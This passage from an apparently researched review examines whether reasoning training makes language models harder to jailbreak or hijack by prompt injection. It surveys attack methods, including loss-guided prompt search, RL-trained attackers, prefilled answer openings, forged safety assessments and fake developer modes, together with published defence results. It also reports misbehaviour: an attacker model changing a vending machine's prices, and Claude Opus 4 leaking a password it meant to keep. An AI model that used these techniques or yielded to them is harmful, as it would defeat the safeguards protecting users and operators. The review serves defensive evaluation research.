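| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15.3% | 1.0% → 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | 4.5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | 0.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | 2.4% → 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | 11.2% → 33% |

Against Phi-4-reasoning, the templates had a success rate of 30% and the trained attacker had one of 97%, but the attacker's figure counts a request as broken if any of 40 tries works. If the tries were independent and every request were equally hard, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce 97%. The rise from 30% may therefore come more from the extra tries than from what the attacker learned.

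The comparison between the defences doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same number of tries. Against fixed templates, the output-level version looked slightly better on Phi-4-reasoning, but the trained attacker broke it on 15.3% of requests and never broke the activation-level version. The attacker broke the output-level version on 67% of the requests it had practised on but only 6% of new ones, so it had apparently found wordings that worked for particular requests rather than a general weakness.

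The trained attacker was also weaker than it could have been. On Qwen3-1.7B with the output-level defence, it did worse than the fixed templates, even with 40 tries. A competent human attacker would also have used the templates.

Prompt injection was harder to stop. The attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with a particular word and could try eight different injected texts on each task. On Qwen3-8B with activation-level training, fixed injections from one benchmark succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on 59.3% of tasks. Eight independent tries at 0.7% would succeed on only about 5% of tasks, so most of the increase came from better attacks. With output-level training, the attacker succeeded on 94.4% of tasks, barely less than the 96.3% without a defence. On Gemma, neither defence made much difference.

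Activation-level training does better against jailbreaks, possibly because its refusals don't depend on what the chain says. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' chains with compliant ones from the undefended models. The activation-level models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-level models complied. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B continue a compliant chain, the chain stayed compliant for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and the model refused in 95% of cases.

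The defence also corresponds roughly to a single direction in the activations. Subtracting this direction from the defended Qwen3-8B removed most of its refusals of jailbreaks, so the training offers little protection against someone who has the weights. Activation-level training also reduced general ability more than output-level training did. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.2% with activation-level training and to 80.7% with output-level training.

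### Safety reasoning in an audio model

In models that take speech, training on safety reasoning data can also stop plain harmful requests without stopping new attacks. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio-7B, which takes speech and writes text, on 1,000 examples from STAR-1 and 2,000 harmless ones, with the questions converted to speech. They tested it with plain and rephrased harmful requests, and with AdvWave. This attack uses the model's weights to search for a burst of noise that makes the model skip its thinking and begin its answer with "Sure".

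| Attack | Original model | STAR-1 training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Rephrased requests | 68.6% | 50.6% | 0% |
| AdvWave, 3 seconds of noise | 90.0% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| AdvWave, 12 seconds of noise | – | 90.0% | 32.5% |

With the safety data, the model refused every plain request, but half the rephrased ones still worked, and longer noise returned AdvWave's success rate to its original level. Huang and colleagues found that the noise shifted the model's activations only slightly, but that this changed the first word of most answers from a refusal to "Sure".

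Rebellion, their alternative, is a form of adversarial training that doesn't need a list of attacks. At each step, it finds the small change that would most increase the model's error on the safety examples, then trains the model to reason safely despite that change. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 36.3%, the same as with STAR-1 training alone. The researchers didn't report an over-refusal rate, so some of the improvement on rephrased requests could come from the model refusing more often in general.

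The 12-second attack made 65% of the Rebellion model's answers begin with "Sure", but only half as many were harmful. In the others, the model typically agreed to help, then reasoned about its safety policies partway through the answer and refused. The noise was tuned only to skip the first round of thinking, so an attack that also targeted the second might succeed more often.

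## Does reasoning training also strengthen the attacker?

An attack's success rate depends on both the attacker and the defended model, so it can rise because attackers improve, even if the defended model stays the same. Reasoning training could plausibly strengthen both. The skills that help a model recognize a disguised request may also help it write one, and attackers can use reasoning models too.

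### Reasoning models that jailbreak other models

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, set four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) to jailbreak nine targets without human help. Each attacker received one of 70 harmful goals and a page of instructions, then had a ten-turn conversation with the target, planning in a chain of thought hidden from the target. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

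The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals got a top-scoring reply at least once. Each goal had 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten replies in each, so a goal counted as a success if any of its 360 replies got the top score. Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies did, depending on the category of harm.

As an attacker, R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the goals, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. R1 sometimes stopped after succeeding, citing ethical reasons, whereas Grok kept prompting for more detail.

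Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target, giving top-scoring replies for only two goals. Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini gave them for about a third of the goals, GPT-4o for 61% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, so a target evidently doesn't need reasoning training to resist this kind of persuasion. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't resist every attack this well, since Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded against it 94% of the time.

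The published version, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), tested whether reasoning helped the attackers by adding DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as an attacker with the same instructions. Only four of V3's 900 attempts got a top-scoring reply, and its average harm score was 0.89, compared with 1.84 for R1. The comparison is fairly good because R1 and V3 share a base model, but it used a small random subset of the goals and only one non-reasoning attacker. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee a good attacker.

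### Can unskilled users do this?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their design supports the part about non-experts. The attacker model plans and writes every message, so running the attack takes no skill once someone has written the instructions.

But no unskilled users took part, and much of the skill was in the attackers' instructions. The researchers refined these instructions through extensive pretesting and included persuasive strategies and ways to respond to refusals. The attackers mostly used the listed strategies and showed little creativity. The study therefore doesn't show that a novice could write equally good instructions, although a novice could copy the published ones. It also doesn't show how much a novice would gain, because the researchers couldn't check the accuracy of most of the harmful answers.

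A simple defence worked well against R1. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm, and only five of 900 attempts then got a top-scoring reply. The researchers didn't tell R1 about the reminder or measure how often it made targets refuse harmless requests.

### The gap between attacker and target

If training improves both attacker and target, an attack's success may depend on the difference between them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 pairs of models. They fine-tuned the attackers to remove refusals that could affect the results, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

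An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its capability score. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve, falling sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

These attackers were ordinary chat models, so the trend concerns general capability, not reasoning training. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and mathematics. Training on mathematics and code might therefore strengthen an attacker less than its higher benchmark scores suggest, unless the planning skills it learns also help it persuade.

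If attackers and targets improved at the same rate, the gap between them would stay the same. But a company may keep a model in service for a long time while attackers switch to newer ones, so an old model can become less robust even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Spending computation on the attack

An attacker can also spend more inference-time compute without using a better model. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, guide the search with a measure of how close each failed prompt came to working:

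loss = −log p(compliant opening | prompt)

The compliant opening is a sentence in which the target agrees to help. A lower loss means the target is more likely to begin that way, even if it still refuses. The search repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes 16 prompts from its current instructions.
2. The program ranks the prompts by their loss on the target.
3. A second model explains what the better prompts have in common, and a third revises the instructions accordingly.
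4. The program keeps the most promising sets of instructions and continues from the best one, returning to an earlier set if the new ones are worse.

Fifteen rounds of the search use 240 queries to the target and well over a thousand loss calculations. With Vicuna-13B, a weak attacker, the search jailbroke Llama 3 8B on 64% of tasks, compared with 20% and 18% for two earlier methods. One of those methods reached 66% with the much stronger Mixtral, so extra computation made up for most of the difference between the two attackers.

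More computation alone isn't enough, though. When one of the earlier methods ran for the same 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, only 11% of its successes came after the third round, compared with 37% for the guided search. The earlier method's only feedback was whether each prompt had worked, which gave it little information for improving later prompts.

To calculate the loss, the researchers needed the target's output probabilities, which o1-preview didn't provide. They therefore ran the search on three open models together and sent all the resulting prompts to o1-preview. This attack succeeded on 56% of tasks, compared with 16% and 20% for the earlier methods. Sending only the best prompt from a search on a single open model worked at most 14% of the time, so much of the gain came from making many attempts.

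### Who pays more?

A defender who relies on longer thinking has to pay for it on every request, because an attack may look like any other request, while an attacker pays only for their own attempts. If a service answers N requests and the extra thinking costs d per request, the defence costs Nd. An attacker who makes k attempts at a each spends ka.

Suppose the service answers a million requests and the extra thinking costs one cent per request, or $10,000 in total. An attacker who pays ten cents per attempt spends $24 on 240 attempts, and would need 100,000 attempts to match the defender's spending.

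However, the defender only needs to make the attack cost more than it is worth, even if the two amounts remain unequal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At $0.10 per attempt, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% would raise the expected cost of a success from $10 to $100. On o1-preview, the highest level of thinking roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed, a modest gain for making every user wait longer and pay for more tokens.

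Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a copy of the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes an automated attacker of the same name that practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one. The attacker changed prices and cancelled another customer's order.

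### At least one success in 100 attempts

Even a 1% success rate is little protection against persistence. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%

Halving the rate to 0.5% lowers this only to 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If one request in 100 always succeeded and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each request would still break only 1% of them. GPT-5-nano showed a milder version of this when tested against an attacker trained to write prompt injections. Single attacks worked 24% of the time, which would imply 94% after ten independent attempts, but the actual figure was 38%. Panfilov and colleagues cite research that explains this pattern. For each request, the chance that the model resists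 every attempt falls exponentially as attempts increase, but the average across requests of varying difficulty falls much more slowly.

Attackers who learn from failure are more likely to succeed on later attempts than on their first ones. A success rate from one-off attempts can therefore understate what an adaptive attacker would achieve, even though it can overstate what simple repetition would achieve.

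### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains models to solve mathematics problems, can also train them to attack other models. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Attacks suit this method because checking one is much easier than inventing one. In a simulated bank, for example, a program can check whether the target agent sent the money. The attacker needs no examples of successful attacks and no access to the target's weights. It doesn't matter if the training ruins the attacker's other abilities.

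An attacker is hard to train against a strong defence because its attempts rarely succeed. With groups of 15 attempts and a 1% success rate, every attempt fails in 86% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. When an attempt succeeds, the attacker tends to repeat it with small variations instead of exploring other attacks.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, made two changes to GRPO to address this. They reward variety when the attacker's outputs become too similar, and give rare successes more weight. For one success in a group of 15, the ordinary advantage is about 3.7. PISmith multiplies it by

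1 + 4 × (0.5 − 1/15) / 0.5 ≈ 4.5

which raises it to about 16.7. The extra weight shrinks as successes become more common and disappears when half the attempts succeed.

An attacker with 4 billion parameters was trained on 100 question-answering examples, then tested on 13 sets of tasks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. With plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded on 5% of attempts. Adding only the extra weight raised this to 9%, adding only the variety reward raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. Given ten attempts, the attacker trained with both succeeded almost every time. The injected goals were fairly mild, such as adding a suspicious link or an advertisement to an answer.

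The attacker started as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so its strength came from reinforcement learning rather than from a long chain of thought. Small attackers can apparently beat much larger targets if they train for the task. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes other small attackers with only 1 billion parameters. This limits the scope of the capability-gap result, which came from attackers that hadn't trained against their targets.

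Training an attacker also spreads its training queries over many attacks. Including its 15,000 training queries, PISmith used about 19 queries per test case, while three methods that searched afresh for each case used between 44 and 114. Adding a second set of agent tasks to PISmith's training data raised its success against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52% per attempt, so the 24% partly reflected narrow training, not just the target's resistance.

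### How published defences fared

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known test of defences against adaptive attackers, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences. For the defences they tested on agents, they used a search in which a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum thinking budget, proposed injections and improved them using feedback. The table gives the attack success rate within 800 queries, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

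| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 74% | 75%, 72% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 99%, 75% | 47%, 76% |
| Repeating the user's request | 95%, 73% | 69%, 75% |
| PIGuard (detects injections) | 71%, 39% | 49%, 54% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 89%, 58% | 71%, 66% |

Successful attacks rarely needed the full budget. The median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but results varied so much between runs that several separate searches might have done better.

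Both targets in the table are reasoning models, but Gemini was no more robust than an undefended Llama 3.3 70B. The search broke both every time. GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack, perhaps because of its safety training. The benchmark's standard injection never worked on it, so a test using only that injection would have made it look invulnerable.

People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios tested with both, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in about 75%.

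The human competition also included Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Thinking raised the share of successful submissions in three of five undefended scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The mix of participants may have differed, but this also suggests that thinking has no consistent effect on prompt injection.

Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. When Yin and colleagues tested seven other defences on a small Qwen model, those that kept nearly all of the model's usefulness let through at least 82% of individual attack attempts. DataSentinel let through 52%, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 55%. Activation-level consistency training did much better against a trained attacker, though mainly on jailbreaks.

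A different kind of defence makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out these defences because an injection can't change the plan, so the attacks would fail in most of their scenarios. These defences don't suit tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

### Using stronger attackers to train stronger models

Developers can also use a trained attacker to improve the target. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks produced real robustness. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this approach, in which an attacker and a group of defending models trained together. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting injections and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the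 attacker had to find new methods.

GPT-Red broke nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. In one test against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Humans had done better than AI attackers in the earlier competition, although the scenarios and targets were different. GPT-Red also outperformed a GPT-5.5 that was only prompted to attack, so its specialized training improved its attacks beyond what general capability provided.

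OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. Fake chains of thought, an attack found by an early version of GPT-Red, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in over-refusal.

The 0.05% figure is the hardest to interpret, because Sol trained on attacks from the same attacker that later tested it. Sol had therefore already seen the attacker's usual methods, though not the test scenarios. In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker trained by other researchers succeeded in about 18% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra is a different model and the tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Training a new attacker against Sol itself and giving it a large budget would be more informative.

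OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that outsiders can't misuse it. Others can still train their own attackers, because PISmith's code is public and its attacker model is small.

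## What do tests of deployed models show?

Companies usually add other safeguards when they release a model to customers. They may scan requests before they reach the model, scan answers before they reach the user, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly attack the model. Tests conducted through a company's service measure the model and these safeguards together. They can show how hard the product is to misuse, but they rarely show what reasoning training contributed.

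Let m be the share of attacks that the model would answer, and b the share of those answers that the company's filters block. The tester sees only

attack success rate = m(1 − b)

A model that answers 40% of attacks, behind filters that block 95% of those answers, has an attack success rate of 2%, the same as a model that answers 2% with no filters. Comparing results with thinking on and off doesn't fully separate the model's effect from the filters', because thinking can change both. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, developers' safeguards include monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Such a monitor has more to read when thinking is on, so the filters could block a larger share of answers even if the model itself is no more careful.

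### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The newest broad comparison is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques later, so for now the index provides little evidence of how well models resist a determined attacker.

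*FORTRESS* (2025) checks for over-refusal by pairing each expert-written adversarial prompt about weapons, terrorism or crime with a harmless prompt. The index likewise uses harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

A combined score can hide large differences between models. Suppose the score is an average that counts refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, the same as one that refused 90% and answered 88%. The first model would be much harder to misuse, but it would also be much more annoying to use because it would fail to answer 30% of harmless requests instead of 12%.

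The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scoring more reliable but removes many of the ambiguous cases in which extra thinking helped o1 least. If reasoning helps most when the rules are clear, the index may make reasoning models look better than a broader test would.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But the closed models' results depend on both m and b, while the open models' results depend only on m, so a gap between the two groups is not evidence that the closed models themselves refuse more reliably. Artificial Analysis also examines refusals by the model and blocks by the provider separately,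 which helps, but when a provider blocks a request before the model answers, the result doesn't show how the model would have responded.

### Openings written by the attacker

Open-weight models give a clearer view of the model itself. They also allow an attack that a closed service can rule out, in which the attacker writes the first words of the response and the model continues from there. Normally, a model draws its first token from P(· | request). If the attacker supplies k tokens, the model instead draws its next token from

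P(· | request, the k supplied tokens)

After an opening that agrees to help, a refusal is no longer a likely continuation.

The largest study of this attack, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), tested 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. An attack counted as successful only if two separate judges rated the answer as strong help. The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and on over 90% against DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss. When an attacker could try all 23 kinds, at least one succeeded on almost every request against nearly every model.

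That last figure is based on 115 tries per request, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no opening. DeepSeek-R1 then gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Repeating the request was therefore enough to cause most of its failures. The openings made much more difference for models that refused more reliably, such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was more robust than the Instruct version. The most effective kind of opening succeeded on over 90% of requests against Instruct, while all 23 kinds together reached only 75% against Thinking. One possible reason is that a model can reconsider a bad opening while it thinks, as Qwen3-8B did after activation-level consistency training. Another is that the researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so a model that spent them all on thinking would have had no room for a harmful answer. Openings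 tailored to a particular reasoning model worked better than generic ones, so any protection from thinking was partial.

In the gpt-oss test, the researchers left the chain of thought empty and put their opening at the start of the final answer. The result therefore shows that gpt-oss's refusals are weak when it can't reason first, not that its reasoning fails.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026, FAR.AI tried the same kind of attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

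They began the model's response with the same short text every time. Many jailbreaks change the request, so a model may comply because it hasn't detected what the attacker wants. A fixed opening leaves the request unchanged and adds no information about the subject. The model could evidently have given the help all along, and its refusals depended almost entirely on how its response began. Qi and colleagues found the same dependence in chat models in 2024. It remained after reasoning training and two more years of safety work, even though these had made models very reliable at refusing direct requests.

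As with gpt-oss, the result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because writing the start of the model's answer can replace the chain of thought. If it does, the model does no reasoning about the request. This limitation hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because any user with the weights can skip the reasoning.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier, through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) then used three attacks, and each worked almost every time.

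| Attack | Success | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak posing as a developer's test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | User's prompt |
| Invented identity with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | Prompt and system message |
| Forged safety assessment at the start of the response | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Prompt, system message and opening |

Developers normally put their instructions for the model in the system message. The test went through DeepSeek's official service, so any filters there didn't stop these attacks either. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

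The forged assessment makes it look as if the model has already judged the request safe. It exploits safety reasoning training, which teaches a model to assess a request and then act on the assessment, so the model may accept a false one. H-CoT used similar imitation against earlier reasoning models.

However, shallow refusals can't explain why the public jailbreak worked. The attacker controlled only the prompt, so the model chose its own first words and still complied. People had shared this jailbreak on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could easily have trained V4-Pro against that one prompt, so the result may reflect the company's priorities more than what reasoning models can resist.

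### The same model on a fixed benchmark

The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks in a test by the cloud company Ubicloud. The test used attacks from an established benchmark, which were generated with two methods from 2023. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 scored 100, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5. These scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the models. A customer who relied on it would not have expected a 15-minute attack to work every time.

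The two tests' results also differ on plain requests, but in the opposite direction. V4 Pro scored 84.4 on refusing them in Ubicloud's test and refused all of them in FAR.AI's. Ubicloud used general collections of harmful requests, while FAR.AI concentrated on the most dangerous subjects, which developers usually train models hardest to refuse.

Early tests of DeepSeek-R1 varied in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 failed all 50 jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. If the prompts were a random sample of some larger set, R1's failure rate on that set was probably above 94%. Zhou and colleagues found a lower failure rate with different prompts, and in their test the non-reasoning V3 did worse than R1. The 50 failures showed that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but not that its reasoning training was the cause.

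### What it costs to break a closed model

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness by how much an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. To estimate this amount, the researchers divided known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote a program that recombines them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. The estimates assume that the attacker uses this program.

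Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Skilled attackers would do better, since expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

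All four models can reason before they answer, so a chain of thought alone can't explain a gap of more than 200-fold, but differences in refusal training, filters and monitors could. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence, but the test doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

Results from November 2026 show a similar gap between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

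| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models did better than Google's here, as they did in FAR.AI's test of the previous generation. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran the same month, the success rate per attempted attack ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are lower than those in most laboratory studies, but those studies mostly tested smaller open models without filters, so the difference doesn't measure how much the models' own refusals have improved.

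### A government test of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, mainly on its skill at cyberattacks. In the results published by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

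The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. According to The Decoder, it did so without objecting. If a model complies with a plain request, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, and the main limit on the harm is the model's skill. Reasoning training can raise that skill even if it doesn't change how often the model refuses.

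K3.1 Pro's 0.3% compliance rate might mean that Moonshot strengthened the model's refusals after Kimi K3. But FAR.AI asked for help directly, while the institutes had Kimi K3 work as an agent on technical tasks, which can look like ordinary security work, so a single model could produce both results.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The most useful test of reasoning's effect in deployed models dates from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results reflect the models themselves more than most tests do. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with two of its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and two of its non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

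One test used 60 questions from StrongREJECT, each with about 20 jailbreak variations. The four models that reasoned were generally robust, and the two that didn't were clearly easier to jailbreak. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, but neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in many other ways.

The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI checked many answers by hand and attributed most of the difference to its automatic grader. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had redirected the user to something legitimate instead of flatly refusing, and the Claude models redirected users more often. Chouldechova and colleagues later described the general problem of a judge whose errors differ between models.

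The scoring method magnifies the effect of such errors because it counts only the tenth of a model's answers graded most harmful, or about two of the 20 for each question. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers, but the grader wrongly gives the worst possible score to a random 5% of its answers. For 64% of questions, the two answers that count would then include at least one misgraded answer. The model's average score would be about 0.55 instead of 1.

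In the other jailbreak test, the models had to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving the answer, while users offered reasons to break that rule. OpenAI reports in its summary that Claude did better with reasoning disabled than enabled. In the detailed results, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. Those are different models, so the gap may have little to do with reasoning.

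It would be surprising if thinking did hurt, because the tutor's rule is clear and easy to check, and more thinking helped o1 most with clear rules. The attacks that worked best may explain it. Far-fetched claims failed against every model, but a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor fooled all but one. A model that reasons about such a message can wrongly decide that the excuse is legitimate. OpenAI found that o3 was more likely than Sonnet to accept appeals to authority, while Sonnet was more likely to accept claims that the rules had changed.

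A model can recognise an attack and still give an unsafe answer. In a test of whether it could keep a password secret, Opus 4 identified one request as an attempt at manipulation and concluded that it shouldn't reveal anything. But in its answer, it explained how it was checking the user's input and included the password in that explanation. This failure was an exception, as Opus 4 scored perfectly on one set of password tests.

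Anthropic's half of the exercise only partly supports OpenAI's conclusion that reasoning models tended to do best. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, was willing to help with misuse more often than o3, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

A developer could settle much of this for its own models by running the same adaptive attacks under all four combinations of thinking on or off and filters on or off. The two runs without filters would show how thinking changes m, and the other two would show whether it also helps the filters. Anthropic already publishes prompt injection results for some of these combinations. Because these runs would only vary thinking in a finished model, they would not measure the effect of the training behind it.
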